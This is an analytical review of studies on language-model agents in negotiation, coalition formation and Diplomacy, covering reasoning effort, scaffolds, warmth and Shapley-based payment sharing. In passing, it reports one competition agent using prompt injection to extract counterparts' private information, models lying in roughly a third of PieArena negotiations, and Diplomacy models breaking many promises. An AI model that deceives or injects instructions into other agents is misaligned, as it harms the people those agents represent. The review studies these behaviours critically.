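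The quality scores reward outcomes that are good for the pair. In one printed game of Deal or No Deal, the players divided a book, two hats and two balls. The first player valued the book at 0, each hat at 1 and each ball at 4. The second valued the book at 6 and each hat and ball at 1. They agreed that the first would take both balls and a hat (worth 9) and the second the book and a hat (worth 7). If the first player had also taken the other hat, the result would have been 10 and 6. Both splits are efficient, meaning neither player could gain without the other losing, so either split would earn full marks. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning helps an agent outbargain its opponent. The players were also two copies of the same model, so neither had an advantage in reasoning.

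Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 31.4 points, about 51% of its score without reasoning, and made it almost four times as expensive to run. Hakimov and colleagues summarise this as a 31.4% improvement for nearly 400% more cost, which understates the relative gain and overstates the added cost, since a 400% increase would make the model five times as expensive. GPT-5 mini came within 2 points of GPT-5 and was the most cost-efficient commercial model.

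The four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) reasoned mostly in English, even when they negotiated in German or Italian. They used German in 6% of their reasoning in the German games and Italian in 3% of it in the Italian ones. Claude 4 reasoned in the language of the game 84% of the time in both. The 2025 version of the study credited "leading commercial models" with this consistency, but Claude was the only commercial model whose reasoning the researchers could check, because OpenAI does not release GPT-5's. In the version published in 2026, Hakimov and colleagues credit only one commercial model.

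Reasoning in English did not obviously harm the deals. Qwen3 scored 78.2 in English games, 74.8 in German and 72.0 in Italian. But reasoning in English is harder to check for a user who reads only German or Italian. The reasoning version of Llama was even harder to follow, because its reasoning in one German game mixed eight languages.

### Creating value and claiming it

Negotiation researchers distinguish value creation, which increases a deal's total worth to both sides, from value claiming, which gets one side more of that worth. Zhu and colleagues measure both in PieArena. A side's surplus is what it gains beyond its best alternative to a deal (BATNA). The total pie is the sum of the two surpluses, and a side's pie share is its surplus divided by that total.

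Suppose the seller whose alternative is worth 400 and the buyer who will pay up to 520 can also choose a delivery date. Fast delivery costs the seller 10 and is worth 40 to the buyer. With slow delivery at a price of 450, the seller gains 50 and the buyer gains 70, so the pie is 120 and the seller's share is 42%. With fast delivery at 475, the seller gains 475 − 10 − 400 = 65 and the buyer gains 520 + 40 − 475 = 85. The pie is 150, the largest possible, and both sides are better off than with slow delivery at 450.

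The slow deal therefore achieved 0.80 of the maximum. A tougher seller who got 490 for slow delivery would have gained 90, or 75% of the pie, but the pie would still have been 0.80 of the maximum. When the two sides negotiate only over price, any deal between their limits produces the same pie. With three or more parties, shares also depend on which parties could make a deal without the others.

To measure value creation, Zhu and colleagues used SnyderMed, a negotiation over several terms of a job offer. At the end of a business-school negotiation course, 23 pairs of students created an average of 87.4% of the maximum joint value. Each model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself, both in its ordinary form and with a scaffold. One module of the scaffold tracks the negotiation and infers what the other side wants, and another sets goals and tactics for each round.

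| Negotiators | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Business students | 0.874 | – |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without a scaffold, only GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students. All three are reasoning models, but they differ from the other models in other ways too. With a scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students. The students' average can only be estimated as between about 0.84 and 0.91, because there were just 23 pairs and their scores varied so much. Claude Opus 4.5 with a scaffold falls within that range, and GPT-5 is clearly above it.

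The scaffold probably helped weaker models by making them do something the best ones already did. Zhu and colleagues found no detectable gain for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, which had little room to improve, but Grok 3 improved enough to match GPT-5. A general instruction to think might not have had the same effect, because the scaffold directed the model to consider the other side's preferences and its own plan for the round. In a job negotiation, the two sides can increase the total value of the deal only by finding out which terms each cares about most.

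### Does reasoning win a larger share?

Zhu and colleagues also had different models negotiate against each other, and estimated each model's skill from its pie shares. In their formula, two equally skilled models can each expect half the pie, apart from any advantage from speaking first or from their roles. A model whose skill is 0.5 higher than its opponent's can expect 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. Shares give more information than wins and losses, since 51% and 90% of the pie would both count as wins.

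Without scaffolds, GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a price, but its lead shrank when the models had them. In negotiations over several terms, giving all 13 models scaffolds moved ERNIE-4.5 from 12th to 7th place and Grok 3 mini from 11th to 8th, so the weaker models gained more from the same help.

Creating value in a negotiation and claiming a share of it seem to be different skills. Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students at increasing the total value of a deal when it negotiated with a copy of itself, but Zhu and colleagues count it among the leading models in competitive negotiations over several terms. Two models that bargain hard may each do well against others and still miss a deal that would benefit both.

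The clearest evidence on reasoning effort comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a supply-chain experiment that ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort in 720 negotiations. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the average length fell from 2.95 rounds at low effort to 2.68 at medium and 2.53 at high. The buyer's share of the surplus stayed between 36.5% and 41.4%, and no difference between effort levels was statistically significant.

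More reasoning therefore saved time, which helps if delay is harmful, but did not change what each side got. If buyer and seller always had the same effort setting, any bargaining advantage would have cancelled out. A better test would give one side high effort and the other low, then swap them. The experiment also had no condition without reasoning, so low effort might already provide most of the benefit.

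GPT-5 also negotiated with business students. In 89 sessions over the price of a property, the student was always the seller, and GPT-5 had a scaffold in only some sessions. In another 55 sessions, a scaffolded GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with students who had just been taught to trade concessions across several terms. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matched or exceeded trained people in these settings. The students had course credit and a lottery at stake, which may have motivated them less than a real salary or house price would.

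### The Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations

According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the Yale research that made the news in December 2026 was an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Yale promoted it without naming the models or the winner. The reported numbers match *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), in which each of five frontier models bargained as buyer and as seller against every model. PieArena comes largely from Yale, but it is probably not the research in the news, because it has 13 models and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

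The models in that study sometimes accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, and failed to walk away when no price could benefit both sides. In PieArena, nearly all agents respected their alternatives, but this is partly a result of how Zhu and colleagues chose the models. They started with 326 and kept only those that passed several tests. One test was a negotiation with no possible deal, which a model had to leave reliably. Another required it to reach a deal no worse than its alternative. Models that haven't been screened this way may respect their alternatives less often.

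The bilateral-trade study tries to fix these failures through training. It first trains two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate synthetic negotiations. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward their bargaining against a fixed frontier model. As with the poker solver, better bargaining after this training would not show that the models' written reasoning had improved.

### Warmth, dominance and a winning prompt

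In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition that compared prompts instead of models. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000.

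Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the agent that won the overall prize used chain of thought. Its prompt had it work through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer. The prize was based on the value an agent claimed, the value it created, the impression it left and how quickly it reached agreement.

One winning prompt is weak evidence that chain of thought improves negotiation. The prompt also included standard advice on preparing for a negotiation, which might have helped even without written reasoning. Other entrants may have used chain of thought and lost. Rerunning the winning prompt without the reasoning step would be more informative. Even then, the result might not apply to current models, because GPT-4o mini is not a reasoning model and has more to gain from being asked to reason.

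Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and also measured dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left better impressions. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points on average and created more value. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents claimed more.

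Both findings can be true because a failed negotiation earns nothing. Suppose a cold agent reaches a deal in 60 of 100 negotiations and gains an average of 70 per deal, while a warm agent reaches 90 deals and gains an average of 50. The cold agent gets better terms but earns an average of 42 per negotiation, compared with 45 for the warm agent. Comparing only completed deals may also exaggerate how much warmth worsens an agent's terms. If warm agents reach agreement in difficult cases where there is little to gain, those extra deals lower their average even if the agents make no extra concessions.

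People wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may also have contained other good instructions. The competition also can't show how much instructions matter compared with the choice of model, because every agent ran on the same model. When agents traded books on behalf of real people in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the model mattered more than the instructions.

### Finding where an agent went wrong

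In all these experiments, a bad result could come from the agent or from its opponent. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the opponent with a program whose rules they knew. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has an agent haggle over a price. At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a limit price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only the resulting offers and messages.

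TERMS-Bench separates errors in belief, offers and acceptance. The seller from the earlier examples might believe that the buyer's limit is 460 when it is 520. To measure beliefs, TERMS-Bench asks the agent to estimate the counterpart's hidden traits and compares the estimate with the truth. The seller might instead judge the limit correctly but ask for only 455. TERMS-Bench measures offers by the share of the available surplus that the agent gains. Finally, the seller might accept 390 when it could get 400 elsewhere. To test acceptance, TERMS-Bench includes negotiations where no price suits both sides and counts how often the agent agrees to a deal anyway.

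When a deal is possible, an agent's average share of the surplus is its agreement rate multiplied by its average share in completed deals. An agent that closes every deal and captures 40% of the surplus averages 40%, while one that closes 80% of deals and captures 60% of the surplus in those averages 48%. The second agent would still rank lower on a benchmark that counted completed deals.

Zhang and colleagues also test whether better information would fix the agent's play. They compare its results when it plays the ordinary game, when they tell it how likely each hidden trait is given the offers and messages so far, and when they tell it the traits themselves. A separate program calculates the best result the rules allow. Suppose an agent earns 50 in the ordinary game, 62 with the correct probabilities and 70 with the traits revealed, and the best possible result is 90. It loses 12 by drawing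 poor inferences, 8 because the evidence is incomplete, and 20 by failing to act well on the information it has.

Unlike Payne in the crisis simulation, Zhang and colleagues change what an agent knows about its opponent and test whether its result improves. An agent could earn less after receiving the correct probabilities, which would mean that its inferences were not what held it back.

The researchers tested 13 agents on the same 1,800 negotiations, along with simple programs that conceded a fixed percentage each round. The frontier models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much surplus they gained, how well they used hints in the other side's messages, how accurate their beliefs were and how often they broke the rules.

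The belief scores rely on what the agents report, which may not be what guides their choices. The best possible result is also specific to this program. The program's messages can reveal its stance, but their tone never changes the price it offers, so TERMS-Bench can't reward an agent for the kind of warmth that helped in the MIT competition.

### Opening offers and dominant models

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) examined anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it, by measuring how closely final prices followed opening offers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself, with the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The correlation between the seller's first proposal and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, so the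 first proposal could predict about 61% and 83% of the variation in final prices (the squares of the correlations).

Ríos and colleagues call this strong evidence of anchoring, but the sellers chose their own opening offers. A seller that opens high may also concede slowly, in which case its bargaining style would explain both the opening offer and the final price. The two would also be equal whenever a buyer accepted the first offer, whatever the reason. An experimenter could isolate anchoring by assigning opening offers at random and keeping everything else the same. The researchers also mention earlier work in which chain-of-thought prompts were not enough to prevent anchoring in language models.

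Sellers with quite different costs often opened with the same few round numbers, especially 50. The researchers treat this as a bias, since a seller should take its cost into account. Hiding the cost can help the seller, because a buyer could work out how low the seller can go if openings rose and fell with cost. But 50 was a poor choice because every buyer in these games would have paid at least 60. A seller that opened at 50 therefore gave up at least 10 compared with selling at the buyer's full limit.

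In a separate tournament, six models played 120 games in each role, with a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. GPT-4.1 bargained much better, although the two models have similar scores on general benchmarks.

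When models played copies of themselves, sellers did better if the gap between cost and limit was small, and buyers did better if it was large. The advantage shifted from sellers to buyers at a gap of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. These differences between models are hard to reconcile with the idea that better reasoning leads every model to the same rational strategy. However, they don't show what reasoning contributes, because the researchers did not compare the same model with and without it.

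### Good deals from poor reasoning

Some successful negotiators in *The Price of Thought* produced reasoning that looked poor. Hakimov and colleagues had GPT-5 read the reasoning in 309 games and mark passages that repeated the same thought or action at least three times. These loops appeared in 60.3% of Qwen3's reasoning texts, more than for any other model, but its results averaged 79.3 out of 100 for quality. Llama looped in 34.3% of its texts and scored much lower. Qwen3 also sometimes lost track of its role and wrote as if it were advising an "assistant" who was playing the game.

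Hakimov and colleagues found that agents' reasoning more often showed awareness of their own role and of the other player in games with good results. It showed this awareness most of the time in 144 of the 167 games with a quality score above 50 (86%), compared with 95 of the 142 games below 50 (67%). They conclude that this awareness is a prerequisite for consistently good results, but their counts support a weaker claim, since 23 games scored above 50 without much of it and most of the games below 50 had it.

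A high score can also come from a tactic that has little to do with judging what a deal is worth. One of the agents best at claiming value in the MIT competition tried to extract its counterparts' private information through prompt injection, which is text that tricks another model into following hidden or inappropriate instructions. The tactic would have worked less well against an agent trained to resist such requests.

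Lying is another tactic that the final deal does not show. According to the judge's ratings in PieArena, Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 39.9%, GPT-5.2 at 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.7%, while xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. Both Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students in SnyderMed, so frequent lying was not necessary for a good joint result. Zhu and colleagues score the agents' numerical accuracy separately for a similar reason, since an agent can miscalculate the value of an offer and still happen to accept a good one.

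Suppose the seller wrongly remembers its alternative as 480 instead of 400, and so demands 500. The buyer, whose limit is 520, agrees. The seller gains 100, twice as much as if it had remembered correctly and accepted 450. The mistake made it bargain harder, and a researcher who looked only at the price would give it a high score. If the buyer's limit had been 470, the same mistake would have prevented a profitable deal.

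Good reasoning can fail in the same way. Suppose a seller can make only one offer and knows that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 400 to 600. If the seller asks for a price p, the buyer accepts with probability (600 − p)/200, and a sale gains the seller p − 400. The average gain is the product of the two, which is largest at a price of 500, where it is 100 × 0.5 = 50. But if this buyer's limit is 480, the buyer refuses and the seller gains nothing. A less careful seller who asked for 450 would have gained 50 from this buyer, but would average only 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 over many buyers.

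## Can agents reason about which coalition to join?

The right prompt can lead agents to form groups that none of them asks to leave, but this is weak evidence that they chose well. In the main experiment on coalition choice, prompting agents with questions about group membership raised the share of stable outcomes to 73%, from 58% with ordinary chain of thought. Under the experiment's payoff formula, however, every agent would have earned more alone. In two later experiments with binding votes, agents often failed to work out whose support they needed.

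### Hedonic games and stable partitions

In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. The outcome is a partition, in which each agent belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly alone. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent wants to move.

Some games have no stable partition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. Together they earn 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent wants to join the strong one, which then wants to leave. Nash stability lets an agent join a coalition without its members' permission, so this cycle never ends.

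Other definitions of stability are more realistic in some settings. Individual stability allows an agent to join a coalition only if this makes none of its members worse off, so the strong agent could keep the weak one out. Core stability requires that no group of agents could all do better by leaving together.

### Six agents and a five-step prompt

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested six agents, two each on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each game was about one question that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In every round, the agents saw how they were currently divided into coalitions and said whether they wanted to move, and then one agent could move. A game ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable.

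The researchers' own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, listed an agent's skill scores and the best score for each skill in its current coalition and in a possible new one. The agent then had to list what each member contributed, identify strengths and gaps, estimate how well each coalition would perform, assess the coordination overhead, and state a preference. The table compares this prompt with others over 400 games per condition. Consistency is how often an agent repeated its preference.

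| Condition | Stable partitions | Consistency | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 58% |
| Each agent joins the group that pays it most | 52.1% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 72% |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 0.74 | 75% |
| Vote over several chains of thought | 62.7% | 0.79 | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 81% |

Ordinary chain of thought therefore added 16.6 percentage points to stability, and the coalition questions added another 14.8. Guo and colleagues also removed one step at a time from their prompt. Stability fell most, by 7.8 points, without the step on strengths and gaps. It fell by 6.1 points without the performance estimate, 4.3 without the list of abilities and 2.4 without the cost of coordinating. When they instead added a single step to the direct question, the step on strengths and gaps again helped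 most, raising stability by 9.5 points.

Groups that mixed models were less stable than groups that ran entirely on Claude (81.2%) or GPT-4 (78.5%), but they answered more questions correctly. Stability also fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

### Consistency and the 35% bound

Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends mainly on consistency. They estimate that a six-agent game involves about 15 decisions, of which five are close calls. With the coalition prompt, an agent answers a close call consistently with probability 0.86 and an easy one with probability 0.98. If every decision is consistent, the game reaches a stable partition about 90% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a lower bound on the chance of stability:

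0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 = 0.470 × 0.817 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The multiplication is correct only if the decisions are independent, which is doubtful because copies of the same models were answering very similar questions. If the answers to all five close calls were always inconsistent together, the first factor would be 0.86 instead of 0.47, and the result would be 0.63. If inconsistent answers never overlapped, all 15 decisions would be consistent only 10% of the time (1 − 5 × 0.14 − 10 × 0.02), and the result would be 0.09. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification, but without it 0.35 is not a guaranteed minimum.

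The bound also partly describes the results it is meant to predict, because the 0.90 factor comes from the same experiment. Replacing it with the researchers' theoretical minimum of 0.38 would lower the bound to 0.15. Even this lower figure relies on their claim that an agent's payoffs in any two coalitions are either equal or at least 0.08 apart, but by their formula, agent 1's payoffs from pairing with agent 2 and with agent 3 differ by only 0.003.

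Across the five conditions with a consistency score, the relationship between stability and consistency is almost perfectly linear. But the agents' preferences also agreed better with the payoff formula in the more consistent conditions. Consistency and agreement with the formula are so highly correlated (above 0.99) that their effects can't be separated with only five data points.

Part of the link between consistency and stability comes from how the researchers measured them. To check whether a partition was stable, they asked each agent whether it would prefer each alternative, repeated every question three times and took the majority answer. An agent that always chose to stay would be perfectly consistent, and six such agents would make any partition stable. The printed prompt lists the current coalition first, so a bias towards the first option could raise both scores.

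### What the agents would have earned alone

The payoff formula provides an independent check on the agents' choices. A coalition's value is the average of its best scores on each of the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members split the value equally. The cost is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two, 0.63 for three and 0.91 for four.

In their worked example, Guo and colleagues compare what two agents would each earn as a pair and in a group of three, but not what they would earn alone. Agent 1 would earn about three times as much alone as in the pair. It has scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40, and agent 2 has 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30. Taking the higher score in each position gives the pair an average of 0.58. Subtracting the cost of 0.37 leaves 0.21, or about 0.10 each, compared with 0.02 each in the group of three. Alone, agent 1 has an average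 score of 0.46, and subtracting a cost of 0.15 leaves 0.31.

The gap is larger with the scores used in the experiment:

| Agent | Mathematics | Facts | Logic | Payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 2 (GPT-4) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 3 (Claude 3) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 4 (Claude 3) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 5 (Llama 3) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
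| 6 (Llama 3) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The best scores among all six agents are 0.68, 0.81 and 0.79, which average 0.76, and no coalition can score higher than that before costs. Each member of a pair can therefore receive at most (0.76 − 0.37)/2, or about 0.20, and each member of a group of three at most (0.76 − 0.63)/3, or 0.04. Larger groups have negative payoffs. Every agent does best alone, so the only partition that is Nash-stable by payoff has all six agents working separately.

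This result does not depend on small errors in the skill scores or on the exact coordination cost. Even with no coordination cost, each member of a pair would get at most 0.38, while the weakest agent would earn 0.66 alone. The agents are good at the same things, so a partner adds little but takes half. Splitting the value differently would not help either. Agents 1 and 2 earn a total of 1.14 apart and 0.36 as a pair, so any split would leave at least one of them worse off than alone.

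The agents did not usually end up alone, forming an average of 2.8 coalitions with the coalition prompt. Six separate agents count as six coalitions, and any other outcome has at least one, so at most 36% of games can have ended with everyone alone (0.36 × 6 + 0.64 × 1 = 2.8). Since 73.2% of games counted as stable, at least half of the stable partitions must have included an agent that would have earned more by leaving. The real share is probably much higher, because the 36% figure assumes that every other game ended with all six agents in one group.

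Two of the comparison conditions also show that the reported figures measure how often agents said they were content with their coalition, rather than stability by payoff. Judged by payoff, random groups would have been stable less than 2% of the time, but 28.3% of them counted as stable. Agents that joined whichever group paid them most should all have gone off alone and stayed there, but only 52.1% of those games counted as stable.

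The results also conflict with the researchers' conclusion that an agent reliably picks the better coalition when its payoff is at least 0.14 to 0.22 higher, depending on the model. Every agent's payoff from being alone was over 0.3 higher than any pair could give it, so agents with that ability should have left.

Some evidence suggests that the coalition prompt improved the choices themselves. The correlation between agents' preferences and the payoff ranking rose from 0.58 with the direct question to 0.71 with the coalition prompt. But an agent could rank groups of two, three and four correctly and still miss that being alone has a higher payoff than any of them. The share of questions answered correctly also rose, from 72% to 81%. If the goal was to answer questions, joining a group may have been sensible, and the payoff formula may be a poor measure of success. The results do not include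 the accuracy of six agents working separately, which would be a useful comparison.

The agents also had little chance of finding the best payoff. The printed prompt leaves out the cost formula and the rule that members split the value equally. It has agents judge how well each group would perform, which encourages them to prefer a capable group over a large personal share.

The paper's example of an agent's reasoning also has a problem with validity. Agent 1, paired with agent 2, considers joining agents 3, 5 and 6. It estimates that its current coalition has a value of 0.42 and a cost of 0.44, and that the other has a value of 0.51 and a cost of 0.64. It then gives the payoffs per member as 0.14 for staying and 0.13 for joining, and decides to stay. If the costs still have to be subtracted, both payoffs are negative. If the values already include the costs, the pair's payoff per member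 should be 0.42/2, or 0.21. The 0.14 is 0.42 divided by three, although the coalition has two members. By the formula, staying was better than joining the other group, but working alone would have tripled the agent's payoff.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis completed in May by the coalition paper's first author (Guo, 2026), repeats the stability figures of 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%, but says they summarise games with 4, 8 and 16 agents instead of six. The earlier paper reports 82.3% for four agents and 64.8% for eight, so the figure for 16 agents would have to be 72.5% to give an equal-weighted average of 73.2%. The paper's formula for larger groups predicts about 48%. The thesis doesn't give separate data for the new games, so it can't count as a replication.

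### What each member contributes

An agent deciding whether to join a coalition also needs to know what share it will get. Equal division can drive useful members away. In the earlier example, two firms (A and B) earn 30 each alone and 90 together. Suppose a third firm, C, earns nothing alone. It raises A's earnings from 30 to 60 if they work together, adds nothing to B's, and raises the total to 120 if all three join. An equal split gives each firm 40, so A and B would do better to leave C out and take 45 each.

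The Shapley value pays each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The shares add up to 120, and no firm or pair can earn more by leaving. A and B, for example, receive 105 between them and could earn only 90 without C. (In other games, the Shapley value does not always keep the group together.)

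*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a chain-of-thought procedure for negotiating payments. During a task, an agent estimates what the team could earn by cooperating and considers whether its planned action helps or harms the others. It asks for payment if the action helps them and offers compensation if it harms them. After the task, the agent assesses its contribution and negotiates a share of the reward. External functions supply the team's total, the agent's contribution and its Shapley value to the prompts, so the agent does not have to calculate them in its reasoning.

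In the simplest test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can go through a door and gain 10. The Shapley value assigns each agent half of the net gain of 9, so the second agent should give the first 5.5, leaving each with 4.5. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and cooperated only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. Reasoning about help and harm during the task led them to cooperate, but often with a lopsided split. The full procedure brought the split close to equal.

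The published formula for the last stage does not compute a Shapley value, because it uses the agent's contribution to the complete team for every order of joining. In the example with three firms, the formula would give A 90, B 60 and C 30, a total of 180 when there is only 120 to share. In the lever game, it would give each agent 9.

A larger test had four heroes fight a monster over up to ten turns. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned 0.5, although the team needed all three. Hua and colleagues compared the negotiated shares of the final reward with "expected" shares at three levels of difficulty. Averaging each hero's share of the team's combined damage, healing and blocked damage over three runs reproduces the expected shares almost exactly. They weren't Shapley values either, because a Shapley value also depends on how the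 team would have done without that hero.

The negotiated shares differed from this tally by an average of 1.0 percentage point with the full procedure and 2.4 points with only the reasoning during the task, which is worse than giving every hero 25% (2.0 points). The full procedure helped agents agree on shares that reflected their recorded work. But in one printed example, the agent listed each hero's damage and healing, added "leadership" to one hero's credit and then assigned percentages, without considering what the team would have lost without each hero.

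None of these agents chose its partners, because the team was fixed. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) likewise assigned three simulated Flemish parties to a coalition and studied the agreement the parties wrote. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, by Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), a language model drafts compromises for coalitions but isn't a member of any.

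### Whose votes are needed?

Voting experiments give a better test of quality, because the researchers know each agent's payoff and the votes decide the result. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of a model represent three groups. One representative chose a plan to put to the vote after hearing a request from another. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

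| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer needed all three votes. It offered the plan that would give its group 77, but the second representative rejected it, so the proposer's group got the fallback of 41. The other compromise would have given the proposer's group 57 and left all three groups better off than the fallback would. If two votes had been enough, the plan worth 77 would have been the proposer's best choice, since the third group would also have gained from it. A proposer therefore has to work out which votes it needs before it looks for the highest payoff.

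Qwen3-Next-80B often failed to reason about which coalition to join. Without extra help, it reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 6 of 60 games, although two of the four plans in every game would have done so. When the prompt stated how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. This was no better than chance, since a plan picked at random would have benefited everyone about half the time. In 17 of the 31 successful games, the model chose the requested plan over the compromise that gave its own group more.

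The voters made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the representative who stood to lose rejected the other 83. Their task was easier because the prompt showed them their own payoff from the offer next to the fallback. The models had to return a choice from a fixed list, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chain of thought would have helped the proposer. The counts supplied one step of the reasoning the proposer needed, which suggests this step was part of the difficulty.

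In an earlier set of games, Ali gave GPT-4.1 the same conflicts under two voting rules. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 votes passed a plan, always at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two votes did. Two representatives could form a winning coalition against the third, but the model rarely found the compromise that would have united all three.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning in a harder version of this problem. Five parties negotiated over five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail, but every game had a deal that the other four could pass without the saboteur and that would give each of them at least their BATNA.

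Reasoning made agents much better at rejecting bad coalitions. Without it, 67.8% of the deals that GPT-5.4 Mini agents reached gave at least one accepting party less than its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), compared with 14.7% with reasoning. Over 200 games, the agents reached about 64 acceptable deals without reasoning and 163 with it. For Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning reduced the share of bad deals from 45.9% to zero. The total number of deals fell from 133 to 83, but the number of acceptable ones rose from 72 to 83.

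Sarker and colleagues let agents carry trust scores from one game to the next, and most agents could identify the saboteur within a few games. Yet when agents received the scores without instructions on how to use them, between 47.0% and 64.5% of games ended without a deal, depending on the model (Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), the scoring method and the mix of parties. The Grok agents missed a deal in more than half of their games even though they used reasoning.

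Some of the private reasoning contained a simple counting error. One agent expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail "regardless of my vote". But a deal needed only four of the five votes, so the saboteur couldn't block it alone, and the agent's own vote could decide the outcome. Other rejections were deliberate. The researchers had told one or two of the four honest parties to bargain hard, and these parties often turned down acceptable offers early in the game in the hope of better ones.

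In games with one hard bargainer, explicit instructions on using the trust scores raised Grok's agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, with the scores themselves unchanged. In games with two hard bargainers, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Similar instructions made no clear difference to Gemini, although under two of the three scoring methods its scores identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok's did in its weakest results.

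## Do alliances hold in games with many rounds?

Agents in long games often let their allies down, but the published results don't show how much of this is betrayal and how much is bad play. In the board game Diplomacy, four models from 2025 broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke promises to act far more often than promises not to act, so bad play may explain many of the failures. None of the experiments measured how long an alliance lasted.

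### Why alliances in Diplomacy are hard to reason about

Diplomacy has seven players, each running a European power, on a map with 34 supply centres. Each centre can sustain one army or fleet, and a player wins outright by holding 18. Every season, the players negotiate and then reveal their orders at the same time. In a variant without talking, players have to signal their intentions through their moves, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which covers expert players' games against earlier Diplomacy programs.

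In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, so a unit needs support from another to dislodge an opponent. Suppose France attacks a German unit in Munich because Italy has promised to support the attack. Without that support the attack fails, and if Italy instead moves into a supply centre that France left unguarded, France also loses ground. France has to submit its orders before it sees Italy's, and it can't read Italy's private messages to Germany. The seven players can hold 21 private two-way conversations, and each player sees only the six it takes part in.

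In Diplomacy, no rule enforces a promise. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win, and two players can't both hold that many, so an alliance has to break before either member can win outright, although the survivors can agree to a draw. A partition of agents into coalitions is stable if no agent wants to move, but one that is stable in one season may not be stable in the next, because each season's gains and losses change who would profit from leaving.

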